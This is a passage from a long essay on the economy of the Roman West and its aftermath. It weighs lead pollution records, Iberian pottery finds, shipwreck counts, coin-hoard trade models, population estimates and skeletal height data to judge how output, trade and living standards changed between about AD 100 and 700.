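The index tends to rise with mining because natural dust does not closely match galena, so the more smelter lead a bog receives, the closer its peat comes to the signature of some ore. But the index does not measure tonnage. Its value after 1950, in the last row, is the lowest in the table, although Arctic lead pollution peaked in the 1970s at 250 to 300 times its early medieval level. By then, petrol, coal and smelters had mixed lead from Australia, the Americas and Asia with European lead, and the mixture no longer resembled any European ore.

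Mixing can also distort earlier comparisons. If Roman lead came from many districts and late medieval lead from only a few, the Roman samples would match fewer ores for the same amount of pollution. The difference between 122 and 130 therefore cannot show that Europe smelted more lead in 1400 than in AD 100. The periods are also too broad to test the date of the Roman decline, since the early Roman one runs to 250 and includes the plague. The peat does provide evidence of a large fall after the early empire, a low point after 500 and a strong recovery after 1000.

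Delile and colleagues also dispute the usual view that Spain dominated Roman lead and silver production. Most of their matches point to the Massif Central in France, the hills along the Rhine, the uplands of central Germany, and Britain. Few point to southern Spain, although about a fifth of their data comes from a bog in Galicia, in the north-west of the country. They also cite the lead ingots from wrecks at Saintes-Maries-de-la-Mer, near the mouth of the Rhône, which archaeologists first attributed to Spain, then to southern France, and most recently, with better ore data, to Germany. The water pipes of Roman Lyon and Vienne also contain mostly Rhineland lead.

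The bog evidence supports taking the northern mines more seriously, but it is weak grounds for demoting Spain. Excavated workings, inscriptions and ancient authors all document Spanish mining on a huge scale, as Delile and colleagues accept. The bogs are most numerous in central Europe, and the prevailing winds tend to carry smoke from southern Spain away from them. Delile and colleagues reply that distance and wind cannot be the whole explanation, because they can detect ores from the Aegean, over 2,500 kilometres away. That may be right, but where lead fell is still an uncertain guide to how much each district produced. New isotope measurements from Greenland ice, reported by McConnell and colleagues in 2025, give their view some support, because they suggest more varied Roman sources than Rio Tinto alone.

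The date of the decline also varied by region. In *High variability between regional histories of long-term atmospheric Pb pollution*, Longman, Ersek and Veres (2020) combined 61 records of lead pollution from peat, lakes, marshes and ice, 35 of them European. They converted the records to a common scale, averaged them in 50-year blocks and looked for dates at which the average shifted. Lead pollution began to fall around AD 25 to 50 in central Europe, around 125 in northern Europe and only around 450 in western Europe. It began to rise again around 1000 in central and northern Europe but around 1400 in the west.

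The Greenland ice gives more reliable dates than the western records, although the western date of 450 fits the political history far better. Ice dates are accurate to a year or two, while radiocarbon dates in peat can be wrong by decades or even centuries. The western average also shows no significant rise until six centuries after Melle's boom in western France, so it evidently misses large events. Still, the disagreement is too wide for dating errors alone to explain. Different districts probably declined at different times, and Longman and colleagues reasonably warn against treating any single record as the history of a region.

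They are less convincing when they describe the centuries after Rome as a time of major technological regress and credit medieval Germans with rediscovering mining and smelting. They list cupellation among the medieval innovations, though Roman workers had used it at Rio Tinto. People were also smelting silver ore at Melle from 602. According to Delile and colleagues, most post-Roman mining took place in districts already mined under Rome. Mining and smelting therefore seem to have shrunk and then grown again.

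### From lead to total output

Even a perfect record of emissions would measure total output only indirectly. One difficulty is the location of the smelters. In the 2018 model, a tonne of lead emitted in Britain left about four times as much in Greenland as a tonne from southern Spain. If a Spanish district emitting 400 tonnes a year had closed and a British one emitting 100 had opened, lead levels in the ice would have stayed the same, even though combined emissions had fallen by three quarters. Location also affected the Roman peak. The highest lead levels of the first century ended in AD 9, when a German army destroyed three legions in the Teutoburg forest and Rome gave up its mines east of the Rhine. Smoke from those mines reached Greenland up to five times as efficiently as smoke from southern Spain, so the drop in the ice record overstates Rome's loss.

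Lead emissions also depend on coinage policy. Silver lasts, so a government can melt old coins instead of buying new metal. It can also put less silver in each coin. Emissions dropped sharply in AD 64, when Nero reduced the silver in the denarius, the standard silver coin, and his mint turned to recycled metal. They peaked briefly in the early second century, when the mint used new metal again. By the later third century a denarius was less than 4 per cent silver, and from then until the middle of the fourth century the state relied mainly on gold and copper-alloy coins, so low emissions in those decades partly reflect monetary policy.

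Silver's durability also makes mining output fluctuate more than the economy. Suppose an empire has 1,000 tonnes of silver in circulation and loses 20 tonnes a year to wear, hoards and exports. To expand the stock by 1 per cent a year, miners must produce 30 tonnes. If the stock shrinks by 1 per cent a year, they need to produce only 10. Mining is then two thirds lower, about the same fall as in lead pollution in Greenland ice after the early empire, although the amount of money changes by only 1 per cent a year.

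The mines may also have run out of ore. Delile and colleagues attribute the late Roman contraction partly to a lack of major new mines to replace the old ones, and partly to the weakening of large state-controlled operations during the third-century crisis. Mining continued on a smaller and more local scale. Losing a good silver mine can hurt an economy, but it does not reduce the wheat harvest.

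Oddo and colleagues were the first to formally test whether lead follows economic conditions, using annual figures from 27 BC to AD 180. Summer temperature, silver coin output and war together explained about a quarter of the yearly variation in lead. Lead tended to be higher when summers were warm, which probably meant better harvests, and lower during war. Explaining a quarter of the variation is a stronger result than it may sound, because winds alone would make the fallout from a smelter with constant emissions vary by more than half from year to year.

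Surprisingly, there was less lead in years of heavier silver minting. If smelters had mainly been supplying the mint, those years should have had more. Oddo and colleagues conclude that most of the lead was produced to meet demand for lead itself, for pipes, buildings and workshops, which they take as a sign of general prosperity. They cite estimates that Roman lead production may have exceeded 80,000 tons a year. Recycled coinage could also weaken the link between minting and mining, so the finding does not rule out silver production as a source of the lead. Their result covers only two stable centuries, and they reject using lead as a universal measure across longer periods, when frontiers, techniques and the uses of lead all changed.

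That objection applies to sceptics as well. In 2020 Pavlyshyn and colleagues examined about five centuries of the same ice record and found no sign of the modest, sustained growth that most historians ascribe to the early empire. Oddo and colleagues reply that such a long comparison confuses changes in territory and technology with changes in prosperity. Saller, crediting the historian Paul Erdkamp, adds the more basic problem that nobody knows mining's share of the Roman economy. If it was 2 per cent, a two-thirds fall in mining would by itself have reduced total output by little more than 1 per cent.

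Other evidence also suggests that lead levels did not always follow total output. In the third century, when Greenland lead was at its lowest, Britain was still smelting iron on a large scale, and excavated water-mills are about as numerous as at any time in antiquity. The contrast is even sharper in East Asia, where Longman and colleagues find low lead from soon after 500 until after 1100. That period includes the first century and a half of the Song dynasty, when China's economy was growing fast. The mismatch is notable even though the study has few Asian records. Andrew Wilson, who worked on the 2018 study, told *The New York Times* that the lead graph does not closely reflect gross domestic product, as the news site Inverse reported, but he called it "probably the best overall proxy for economic health we've got". The ice is excellent evidence for lead and silver mining, and it dates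 the fall to the second century, but judging whether ordinary trade fell too requires evidence from pottery and cargoes.

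## Trade in the western Mediterranean, 400 to 700

Pottery finds suggest that Mediterranean trade fell much later than lead production did. In the third century, when Greenland lead levels were at their lowest, African tableware reached about as many places in Spain and Portugal as it had in the second. By AD 400 it reached far more. Gruber (2025) drew these results from reports on 4,883 archaeological sites in *The chronological and geospatial dynamics of fineware ceramic imports*. In this region at least, lead is a poor guide to how ordinary goods moved, and the trading network was still large when Roman rule began to fail.

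### State grain and private plates

Rome had far more people than the farms around it could feed, so the government collected grain and olive oil as tax in the provinces and shipped them to the capital, a system called the *annona*. In the fourth century much of this supply came through Carthage from Roman Africa, roughly modern Tunisia and eastern Algeria. The ships belonged to private owners, who received tax and customs exemptions for carrying the state's cargo. Merchants could put their own goods in the remaining space.

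African amphorae carried wine, and probably oil and salted fish, to southern Gaul, where towns such as Arles and Narbonne also bought Spanish oil and fish sauce and a little eastern wine (Bonifay and Pieri 2020). The amphorae have survived well, as has African Red Slip ware, an orange tableware made in Tunisian workshops. In his chapter of *Maritime Archaeology and Ancient Trade in the Mediterranean* (Robinson and Wilson 2011), Andrew Wilson dates the first large exports of this tableware to about AD 90. Merchants sold it all round the Mediterranean from the third century to the seventh. The potters kept changing its shapes, so a specialist can often date a broken rim to within fifty years.

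These imported plates reached poorer households more often near the sea or a navigable river. In the Guadalquivir valley of southern Spain, which had olive farms and a navigable river, Gruber found the main late type at 444 of the 482 sites with any late Roman tableware. On the plateau around modern Madrid, it turned up at 29 per cent of villas but only 8 per cent of other rural sites. Inland potters made their own tableware, mostly in African shapes, and this reached about a fifth of the humbler sites. A poor household far from the sea could therefore still own a decent factory-made plate, though it was more likely to be a local copy than an import.

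### How the network shrank

Gruber sorted the African plates into five groups by date and, for each group, counted the sites in Spain and Portugal that had at least one plate.

| Approximate dates of the plates | Sites with African tableware |
|---|---|
| 275–350 | 398 |
| 350–425 | 760–780 |
| 425–500 | 302 |
| 500–575 | 317 |
| After 575 | 186 |

The number of sites with sherds fell by about 60 per cent in the fifth century and about 42 per cent in the mid-sixth. A site with one sherd counts as much as a site with a thousand. Gruber included more plate shapes in the later groups to avoid exaggerating the decline.

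In Spain, the interior lost Mediterranean trade first. No site on the northern plateau has African plates from 425–500. In the middle Guadalquivir valley the number of sites fell by 97 per cent, though this figure is based largely on surveys published between 1974 and 1991. Newer surveys nearer Seville show a smaller fall, from 101 occupied sites in the fourth century to 77 in the fifth and 28 in the sixth.

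Imports to Seville, the port at the bottom of the valley, hardly fell at first. One large rubbish deposit there contained just under 1,000 sherds of the main African ware from 250–450 and just over 500 from 450–550, about five a year in both periods. Upriver at Córdoba, excavators found eleven sherds of a type of plate that was common until about 425 and only one of its successor. Evidently ships were still reaching the coast, but the trade that had carried their cargoes inland was failing.

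Most inland potteries had also stopped production by about 500. A break in sea trade cannot explain this, because their wares had travelled only short distances by road. Some potters were making rough imitations of African plates in the later fifth century, so people had not simply stopped wanting Roman ones. The closures look more like those in Britain, where workshops lost their customers as well as their trade routes.

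On the coast, trade held steady for another century, and new suppliers appeared. From about 450, tableware from the Aegean coast of modern Turkey began to arrive in quantity, and some of it went on round the Atlantic to Britain. Gruber's 2024 article on these eastern wares, summarised in the Mary Jaharis Center's *New Issue of Journal of Late Antiquity (Spring 2024)* (2024), records them at 202 of more than 4,000 Iberian sites. Imports grew until about 550, then dropped sharply and never recovered. Gruber puts the fall in eastern imports at 90 per cent. Trade survived into the seventh century only on a tiny scale, though archaeologists had tended to stress the few sherds from that period as proof of its survival. Gruber considers war, pandemic disease, and changes in taxation and taste as possible causes of the decline.

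Other places kept their trade links for longer. Mediterranean goods stopped reaching the Irish Sea between the late sixth and early seventh centuries. Rome still received African plates and amphorae in the later seventh century, although by then these goods may have gone mainly to churches and monasteries. African exports dwindled after the first Arab invasions of the 640s and ended around 700.

### What the wrecks add

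Shipwrecks should reflect trade across the whole sea, and they appear to show a much earlier collapse. In the list of 1,646 wrecks that Wilson used, the first century AD has the most. The second and third centuries each have less than a third as many, and the fourth century has slightly fewer than the third century. The fifth has less than half as many as the fourth, and under a sixth of the first-century number. Wrecks become scarcer still after 700, and very few are known from the next three centuries.

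Wilson discounts the early part of this decline, since African exports were growing in the second century. The mismatch arises partly because divers have explored the northern shores of the Mediterranean far more than the coast of North Africa, so a ship that left Carthage and sank near home is probably missing from the list. A cargo of grain also leaves no mound on the sea bed, which hides many of the state's shipments. Some of the apparent collapse after Rome reflects the switch from amphorae to barrels, which was largely complete in the western Mediterranean by sometime between 500 and 1000.

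Ships may also have sunk less often. In *Ship Losses and the Growth of Roman Harbour Infrastructure*, Robinson, Rice and Schörle discuss better harbours, and larger vessels with bilge pumps, as possible reasons for the falling count. They also cite Michael McCormick's collection of wrecks from AD 300 to 1500, which shows a much gentler late antique decline than the older graphs. Researchers have continued to enlarge and combine the lists, as in Strauss, Wilson and Flohr's *Shipwrecks Database* (2017) and More, McCormick and colleagues' *Summary Geodatabase of Shipwrecks 1500BCE-1500CE, Status 2020* (2021). However, adding more wrecks from the same coasts will not remove the bias. The wrecks support a decline in shipping after 400, but I would not use them to estimate its size.

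### The loss of Carthage

The best-known explanation for the decline of western trade comes from Chris Wickham's *Framing the Early Middle Ages*. Historians call the flow of tax grain and oil from Carthage to Rome a "tax spine" because so much other trade depended on it. The Vandals took Carthage in 439 and kept the African revenue for themselves. On Wickham's account, this ended the subsidy that had made other goods cheap to ship.

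Suppose a voyage from Carthage to Rome costs 1,000 coins. Carrying the state's grain covers 900, so 2,000 plates in the spare space have to earn only the other 100, or a twentieth of a coin each. If the grain shipments end and the shipowner finds other cargo to cover only 500, the plates have to earn a quarter of a coin each. Buyers in a rich port may still pay that, but a farmer far inland, who also has to pay for a boat and a mule, may not. We should therefore expect the trade to shrink slowly towards the coast rather than stop at once.

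Guy Halsall disputes this account in *Reflections on 'The End of Western Antiquity'* (2023). He argues that African traders went on supplying Italy and southern Gaul after about 440 much as before, and even found new markets, though the quantities continued an earlier decline. African goods were scarce in northern Gaul in the fifth century, as they had been in the fourth. Halsall thinks the end of the imperial economy did its damage in that region, whose farms had mainly supplied the Rhine army.

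He also points to the eastern empire's reconquest of Africa in the 530s. If the tax spine had been so important, we would expect the emperor to have restored it for Rome once he held that city too. Instead, African exports shifted towards the east, although Constantinople already had plenty of grain from Egypt.

Halsall is describing routes, which can survive a large fall in volume. In Spain even the number of places served fell sharply, so "continuity" would be misleading. But his dating has good support. Gruber cites pottery specialists who found that African production was already falling when the Vandals took Carthage, and that the fall then paused slightly instead of speeding up. Others found that exports to the east had begun to decline several decades earlier. Gruber's own groups of plates each span 75 years, too long to distinguish a fall that began in 410 from one that began in 439.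 Spain had also lost markets for its own exports, and with them the income that paid for imports. The loss of the tax spine is unlikely to have started the decline, but it probably deepened it and made trade harder to revive.

Halsall adds a cultural cause of his own. He thinks that east and west lost interest in each other after the mid-sixth century, and cites three letters in which Pope Gregory the Great offered ship timber to the patriarch of Alexandria. The Egyptians sent ships too small to carry it, and the patriarch apparently did not reply. The letters are thin evidence for a change of attitude across the Mediterranean, and Halsall presents this change as only one cause among several. His proposal tries to explain the puzzling disappearance of Mediterranean goods from north-western markets just as those markets were beginning to revive.

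### Pirenne's thesis

In the 1920s and 1930s the Belgian historian Henri Pirenne dated the break much later. He argued that the Germanic kings had kept Roman institutions and Mediterranean trade largely intact, and that the Arab conquests of the seventh century then closed the sea. In his account, the Frankish kingdom was cut off from the Mediterranean and turned north, and so "without Mohammed Charlemagne would have been inconceivable". His evidence was mostly the disappearance of eastern luxuries north of the Mediterranean, where writers stopped mentioning silk and spices, scribes stopped using papyrus, and mints stopped striking gold coins.

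The Spanish pottery is hard to reconcile with Pirenne's argument, because the interior had lost its imports two centuries before the Arabs arrived in 711, and the coast had lost most of its imports by about 550. Richard Hodges and David Whitehouse had already argued in 1983, from archaeology, that western trade fell steeply in the sixth century. Halsall adds that piracy could not have kept the sea closed to trade, since pirates need merchant ships to rob. Pirenne also believed that most long-distance trade ran from east to west, which would mean that Arab raiders were attacking ships that had sailed from Arab ports.

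### From coins to trade flows

Boehm and Chaney (2026), in *Trade and the End of Antiquity*, tested Pirenne's thesis using records of 494,229 coins from 5,625 finds buried between 325 and 950. The mint and date were known for 270,500 of the coins. When a merchant in Italy bought African oil, coins went to Africa in payment, so an Italian coin in an African hoard is evidence of African exports.

Coin finds are difficult to use as evidence of trade because a coin may change hands many times before somebody buries it. Suppose two regions each spend 90 per cent of their money at home and 10 per cent on imports from the other, and no coins are lost. Of 100 coins minted in the first region, 90 are in that region after one round of spending, 82 after two, and only about 55 after ten. A historian who counted the coins after ten rounds would conclude that the two regions traded almost as much with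 each other as at home.

Boehm and Chaney use the coins' ages to undo this mixing. In the simplest version of their model, the coins that survive to age *a* are distributed as M × [(1 − λ)Π]^*a*. M is the number minted in each region, λ is the share lost or melted down in each period, and Π is the table of how much each region spends in every other. Π applies once for each period of a coin's age, so they can estimate it by comparing young coins with old ones. They divided the area into 13 regions and time into 20-year periods, then searched for the trade costs, minting and productivity that best reproduced the mixture of coins in the finds.

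They use only each coin type's share of the finds, not the number of finds. If metal detecting is legal in one country and banned in another, the first will report more hoards, but that alone does not change the proportion of foreign coins in them.

In the estimates, doubling the travel time between two regions cuts their trade to about an eighth. The new border between Islamic and Christian lands reduced trade across the Mediterranean to less than 1 per cent of what it would otherwise have been, and trade across the land frontier with Byzantium to about 14 per cent. Trade between the northern and southern shores fell from around 4 per cent of Mediterranean income in the late sixth century to below 1 per cent after the late seventh. Trade among the southern regions stayed between 5 and 10 per cent, and rose in the early eighth century.

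Pirenne was therefore right about a break between north and south, but wrong that the Mediterranean emptied of shipping. These figures are also consistent with the earlier collapse in Spain, because Boehm and Chaney count Spain as a southern region throughout and so leave African plates sold there out of the north–south figure.

The estimates for whole regions compare the years 460–620 with 700–900. The table uses the version of the model that allows for barter, which Boehm and Chaney consider the most credible, and shows whether the direction of change is the same in all six versions they tried.

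| Region | Consumption relative to the whole area, later period ÷ earlier | Do all six versions agree on direction? |
|---|---|---|
| Francia and Germania | 7.3 | Yes, up |
| Aquitaine and Basque Country | 3.6 | Yes, up |
| Arabia and Yemen | 3.1 | No |
| Spain and Portugal | 1.7 | Yes, up |
| North Africa west of Egypt | 1.3 | No |
| Eastern Caliphate | 1.05 | No |
| Iraq and western Iran | 1.02 | No |
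| Northern Syria and Caucasus | 0.96 | No |
| Egypt | 0.95 | Yes, down |
| Greater Syria | 0.76 | No |
| Northern Italy and Balkans | 0.70 | Yes, down |
| Southern Italy | 0.62 | Yes, down |
| Byzantine heartlands | 0.21 | Yes, down |

The estimated directions of change are more believable than their sizes. In the main version, without barter, the relative consumption of Francia and Germania rises about 25,000-fold, which is too large to take literally. The method also cannot detect a fall that hit every region at once. A region that lost a third of its output while the others lost half would appear to have grown. The Frankish north could therefore have been poor despite its apparent rise.

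Coins also crossed borders as plunder, ransom and tribute, but the model counts all these movements as trade. A more serious problem is that it assumes coins were lost at the same rate everywhere. If rulers on either side of the new frontier melted down foreign coins, goods could have crossed it more freely than the hoards suggest.

Despite these doubts, the timing counts against any explanation that relies on the Arab conquests alone. Average income in the Mediterranean regions began to fall relative to that of the whole area in the early sixth century, over a hundred years before the conquests. An earlier version, Boehm and Chaney's *Trade and the end of antiquity* (2024), examined what caused the shift and attributed less of it to the fall in trade than to technical progress and minting. The 2026 version only describes the shift.

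### The eastern Mediterranean

The eastern provinces kept their government, and their trade continued for two centuries. Ships carried Egyptian tax grain to Constantinople, much as they had carried African grain to Rome. Boehm and Chaney estimate that the Byzantine heartlands, roughly modern Turkey and Greece, remained among the richest regions in the area they studied until the early seventh century.

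The eastern economy then contracted too. The Persians captured Alexandria in the late 610s and cut off Constantinople's grain. The empire closed several provincial mints in 629–630, before Arab armies took Syria and Egypt over the next two decades. According to Halsall, the old eastern trading network collapsed within a couple of generations.

Trade continued while tax grain was being shipped and shrank after the shipments stopped, which fits Wickham's mechanism rather well. But the shipments stopped in the middle of the war of 602 to 628, and armies that repeatedly cross the same farmland destroy the surplus that merchants would have sold. The eastern case therefore doesn't show how much of the decline came from losing the subsidy and how much came from the war.

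Not every eastern region declined with Constantinople. Potters in Palestine kept making wine amphorae under the caliphs, according to the Leiden Medievalists Blog, and Boehm and Chaney place the peak of Syrian consumption in the early eighth century, when Damascus was the capital of the caliphate. Merchants there had lost most of their customers across the sea, but they could trade within a single state that stretched from Spain to the Indus.

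## Population and living standards after Rome

Western households lost imported plates and oil, but most people in ancient economies spent most of their income on food. The survivors could have eaten better than their ancestors even as total output shrank. Whether they did depends on how many people there were, how much each could grow, and how much of the crop landlords and tax collectors took.

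### How many people

The Roman state counted its subjects, but almost none of the records survive outside Egypt. *Health and wealth in the Roman Empire* (Jongman, Jacobs and Klein Goldewijk, 2019) explains that ancient writers preserved some census totals for Italy from the last two centuries BC, and that scholars have disagreed for a century about whom those totals include. Estimates for the western provinces rest on even weaker evidence.

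In *Rome*, a post on his blog ACOUP, the historian Bret Devereaux reproduces Bruce Frier's estimates of each region's population in AD 164, just before the Antonine plague, and the approximate year it returned to that level.

| Region | Population in AD 164 (millions) | Year regained |
|---|---|---|
| Gaul and Germany | 9.0 | 1200 |
| Italy | 7.6 | 1250 |
| Spain and Portugal | 7.5 | 1200 |
| Danube provinces | 4.0 | 1100 |

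The *Atlas of World Population History* shows a faster recovery. In Slate Star Codex's *Highlights From The Comments On Dark Ages*, David Friedman reads its graph as showing 36 million people in Europe in AD 200, 31 million in 400 and perhaps 30 million in 450. The population fell for another 150 years, then recovered and passed its Roman peak in about 1000. The *Atlas* probably shows an earlier recovery partly because it includes northern and eastern lands that Rome never ruled. If its figures are roughly right, Europe had lost a sixth of its people by 450, when emperors still governed the West.

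Archaeologists try to improve on such guesses with field surveys. They walk a district, collect broken pottery from the surface, use it to date each settlement, and estimate population by assuming a number of inhabitants for each size of site. In much of the West, the number of rural sites fell by half or more, starting in the late third or fourth century, and Ward-Perkins cites a survey near Rome in which it fell by three quarters. However, people had switched from tile and stone to wood and thatch and owned fewer pots, so a sixth-century village is much harder to find than a second-century villa. Devereaux accepts this but thinks the fall is too large and consistent to be an illusion. He also takes the fall as evidence that townspeople did not simply move to the countryside.

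Luke Kemp, who studies the collapse of civilisations, writes in *The rewards of ruin* that the city of Rome shrank from around 1 million people to around 30,000. The city had held roughly an eighth of Italy's people, on Frier's figure. Kemp points out that many residents left when the free grain stopped, and that graves and artefacts seldom show whether a population died or moved away.

### Land, labour and technique

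The English economist Thomas Malthus argued that population growth presses against a limited supply of land. A simple version of the argument is

y = A(T/L)^(1−a)

where y is output per head, A is technique, T is land and L is labour, which here means the number of people. The exponent 1 − a measures how much extra land per person helps. When L falls, each survivor has more land and output per head rises.

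Technique, the A in this formula, includes more than tools. Devereaux argues that Roman farmers who could rely on a market grew whatever suited their soil and put the surplus into draught animals and manure. Without a market, a prudent farmer grows a little of everything in case one crop fails. A can therefore fall when markets disappear, even if farmers still know how to plough.

Suppose that technique (A) falls by 20 per cent, population (L) falls by 40 per cent, land is unchanged and 1 − a is 0.4. Output per head falls by about 2 per cent, to 0.8 × (1/0.6)^0.4 = 0.98 of its old level. Total output falls by about 41 per cent, to 0.98 × 0.6 = 0.59 of its old level. If technique had not changed, the same loss of people would have raised output per head by 23 per cent. Total output can therefore fall a great deal while the average person's income barely changes.

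Population also responds to income, since hungry parents lose more children. If births and deaths balance at some income y*, the formula gives a long-run population of L = T(A/y*)^(1/(1−a)). With the same exponent, a 20 per cent fall in A eventually reduces population by 43 per cent. In Devereaux's account, markets failed, people became poorer, more mothers and infants died, and the population settled at a lower level. He thinks the loss of population resulted from misery and brought the survivors little relief.

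But in this model, income returns to y* once the population has adjusted, so the model can explain centuries of poverty only if something else changed too, such as a fall in y*. That could happen if disease became less common, because the population could then sustain itself on a lower income. The evidence from skeletons bears on this possibility.

### Taller people and smaller cattle

*The Biological Standard of Living in Europe During the Last Two Millennia* (Koepke and Baten, 2003) compiles the heights of 9,477 people from 314 sites, mostly estimated from leg and arm bones. The table gives the results up to the tenth century, adjusted for sex, region, social status and migration.

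| Century AD | Height compared with the second century (cm) | People measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | +1.0 | 261 |
| 2nd | 0 | 1,008 |
| 3rd | +1.0 | 452 |
| 4th | +0.2 | 684 |
| 5th | +1.4 | 362 |
| 6th | +2.8 | 1,069 |
| 7th | +2.0 | 869 |
| 8th | +1.1 | 424 |
| 9th | +1.2 | 681 |
| 10th | +0.9 | 207 |

A 2.8-centimetre rise in height is substantial, since studies of later periods associate each extra centimetre with about 1.2 years of life expectancy. But the samples are badly matched by region. Britain supplied 711 of the 1,008 people from the second century but 2 of the 1,069 from the sixth. The adjustment for region is valid only if the height difference between Britons and other Europeans was the same in every century. The Mediterranean sample has only 11 people from the second century and 35 from the sixth, and the rise there is not statistically significant. Height estimates also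 depend on the formula used to calculate them from bones. Three common formulas give average heights of 166.1, 169.7 and 170.7 centimetres for the men in this sample, so Koepke and Baten had to convert all their figures to one standard.

Jongman and colleagues avoided that last problem by using bone lengths directly instead of estimating heights. They gathered more than 35,000 bone measurements from over 10,000 adults born between 500 BC and AD 750, put the lengths of four long bones on a common scale, and calculated a score from the variation that the four shared. The score has no units, so it cannot show how many centimetres people gained. It fell during the last two centuries BC, reached its lowest point in the later first century AD, then rose slowly from the second century and much faster from the fifth. Jongman's earlier pilot study, with far fewer skeletons, had instead found that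 thigh-bone length collapsed in the fifth century. Devereaux first relied on the pilot study and later added a correction to his post.

Most other evidence suggests that living standards fell. In Italy, deposits of animal bones peaked around AD 50, reached a second, lower peak in the fourth and early fifth centuries, and had almost disappeared by 650. Ward-Perkins gives the average height of cattle as 115.5 centimetres in the Iron Age, 120 under Rome and 112 in the early Middle Ages. Devereaux infers that farmers who underfed such valuable animals were short of food themselves.

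Bone deposits and cattle size are both indirect measures of living standards. The deposits reflect total meat consumption, so if population fell by 40 per cent, they should have fallen by 40 per cent even if nobody's diet changed. They actually fell by more, but archaeologists also find fewer settlements from the period. Smaller cattle might mean that their owners were hungry, or that farmers no longer bred heavy animals for a commercial market.

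The evidence on housing and household goods is stronger. Roman houses often had metal hinges, locks and even window glass, and Jongman and colleagues consider them far better than the houses of earlier or later centuries. In western Germany, datable building timber becomes more common again around 500, but at less than half the level of AD 100. At Nettuno, south of Rome, Jongman and colleagues found that even the amount of fine pottery and amphorae per person rose and fell with the Roman economy. Archaeologists also use pottery to find and date the settlements from which they estimate population, so the pottery and population figures are not independent.

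Wages seem to have fallen long before Roman rule ended. In Egypt, family incomes rose from about twice subsistence at the start of the first century AD to about four times in the 160s, then dropped around the time of the Antonine plague. Diocletian's edict on maximum prices of 301 implies incomes only just above subsistence. There are few such figures, and the edict shows what the government wanted employers to pay, which may differ from what they paid. Still, a fall in wages just after an epidemic is the opposite of what the simple Malthusian model predicts.

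### What height measures

Children grow with the nourishment left after their bodies have kept warm, worked and fought infection, so well-fed children who are often ill can grow up short. Jongman and colleagues think this best explains why the Romans were short despite their prosperity. Roman towns were crowded and dirty, and many houses had the toilet in the kitchen. Malaria killed many people in Italy in late summer, and fish sauce may have spread intestinal worms. The ships and roads that brought cheap goods to the towns also brought infections.

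Town life was evidently bad for health under Rome, but crowding in towns cannot fully explain the poor health of the period, because rural infants were also worse off than those of the Iron Age. The Past's *Assessing the impact of Roman occupation on health* reports signs of poor health in 26 per cent of Iron Age infant skeletons, 41 per cent of Roman rural ones and 61.5 per cent of Roman urban ones. Among women, the figures were 62.1, 63.5 and 81.1 per cent.

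Diet may also have mattered. Koepke and Baten argue that people in thinly settled regions could keep more cattle per person and so drink more milk, which could not be transported well enough to supply large towns. They tested this by comparing heights with population density, urbanisation, climate and inequality. The estimated effect of density was in the expected direction but too uncertain to rule out chance. The test also relies largely on population figures from the *Atlas*, so it shares their weaknesses.

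Migration could have raised average heights without improving anyone's health. Koepke and Baten found that people buried in central Europe with Mediterranean grave goods were about 4 centimetres shorter than their neighbours, so the average would rise if such people left or tall northerners arrived. Jongman and colleagues doubt that migration explains the rise, because nearly every region has a similar pattern. They leave the question open for Britain, where bone lengths rose between about AD 350 and 550, a period that overlaps with the Anglo-Saxon settlement but begins before it.

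Devereaux is more worried about burial customs. Until the first century AD many Romans cremated their dead, and perhaps the rich did so more often, so the surviving skeletons may come disproportionately from the poor. A rough calculation suggests that this bias is too small to explain the whole rise of 2.8 centimetres. In later European populations, the middle and upper classes were typically 2 to 4 centimetres taller than the lower class. If the richest fifth were 4 centimetres taller than everyone else, removing all of them would lower the average by 0.8 centimetres. Removing the richer, taller class would lower it by 2.8 centimetres only if that class made up 70 per cent of the population. The rise is also measured from the second century, when cremation had already become less common.

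### Taxes, rents and peasants

Kemp attributes much of the improvement to the end of the Roman state, which had taken part of the harvest, often as grain. Without these taxes, he argues, peasants kept more food and could raise animals instead of growing grain. He adds that tooth decay and bone damage declined after Rome fell. Chris Wickham similarly argues in *Framing the Early Middle Ages* that weak aristocracies left many peasants with more independence and lighter rents. Landowners' spending had supported much of the trade in goods, so fewer fine goods could mean that the rich were taking less from the poor.

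Output per head can fall while peasants eat more. Suppose a household harvests 100 baskets of grain and gives up 40 in tax and rent, leaving 60 to eat. If failing markets cut the harvest to 85 but weaker lords can collect only 20, the household has 65 to eat, about 8 per cent more than before, despite producing 15 per cent less.

The timing does not fit this explanation very well. Bone lengths began to improve in the second century, when the Roman state was strong, and in Britain they began to rise about half a century before Roman rule ended. Jongman and colleagues spread poorly dated skeletons over several periods, which could make a sudden rise look gradual but probably would not move its start back by two or three centuries. Kemp's most striking figure, that Italians under the empire were 8 centimetres shorter than they might have been, is also weak because it assumes that heights would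 have kept increasing at the same pace as before Rome's rise.

Devereaux and Ward-Perkins make a stronger case about possessions. Lower rents don't explain why poor households had fewer and worse goods than their ancestors, since a peasant who kept more grain should have had more to exchange for a good pot. Ward-Perkins's explanation, that the makers and the markets had gone, is more plausible. The evidence that western peasants went hungry for centuries is much less convincing, because the people who supposedly lived through that hunger were taller on average. Peasants most likely owned less but were healthier, and perhaps no worse fed.

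### Plague and cold in the sixth century

Devereaux describes European population growth between about 600 and 900 as very low. If peasants were reasonably well fed, their numbers should have recovered quickly. Repeated epidemics are one possible reason they did not. Bubonic plague reached the Mediterranean in 541, under the emperor Justinian, and returned in at least seventeen more waves until about 750.

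Historians disagree greatly about how many people the Justinianic Plague killed. According to *Modeling the Justinianic Plague*, "maximalists" put the deaths within a few years at a quarter to a half of the eastern empire's population, or 15 to 100 million people. The upper figure is impossible for the eastern empire alone, since it matches the high estimate for the population of the whole Roman Empire at its peak. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* cites a much lower estimate of 5.6 million deaths in the first wave. That estimate applies Constantinople's estimated death rate of 20 per cent to the whole empire, although the crowded capital may have suffered far more than the villages.

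Harper (2016) is among the historians who think disease and climate played a large part in Rome's fall. *Barbarigenesis and the collapse of complex societies* includes a table, drawing on Harper's work, that puts Europe's population loss from the Plague of Justinian at 25 to 50 per cent, with a question mark beside the figure. In *New Approaches to the 'Plague of Justinian'* (2021), Peter Sarris argued that the plague was severe, relying mainly on evidence of how the government reacted. According to the University of Cambridge's summary of his argument, Justinian issued a law to support bankers in March 542, amid what he called the "encircling presence of death". In 544 he tried to cap wages, complaining that workers had become greedy. His mints also issued lighter gold coins, the first reduction in their weight since the fourth century. The attempt to cap wages is good evidence that labour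 had become scarce, at least where the emperor's officials noticed it.

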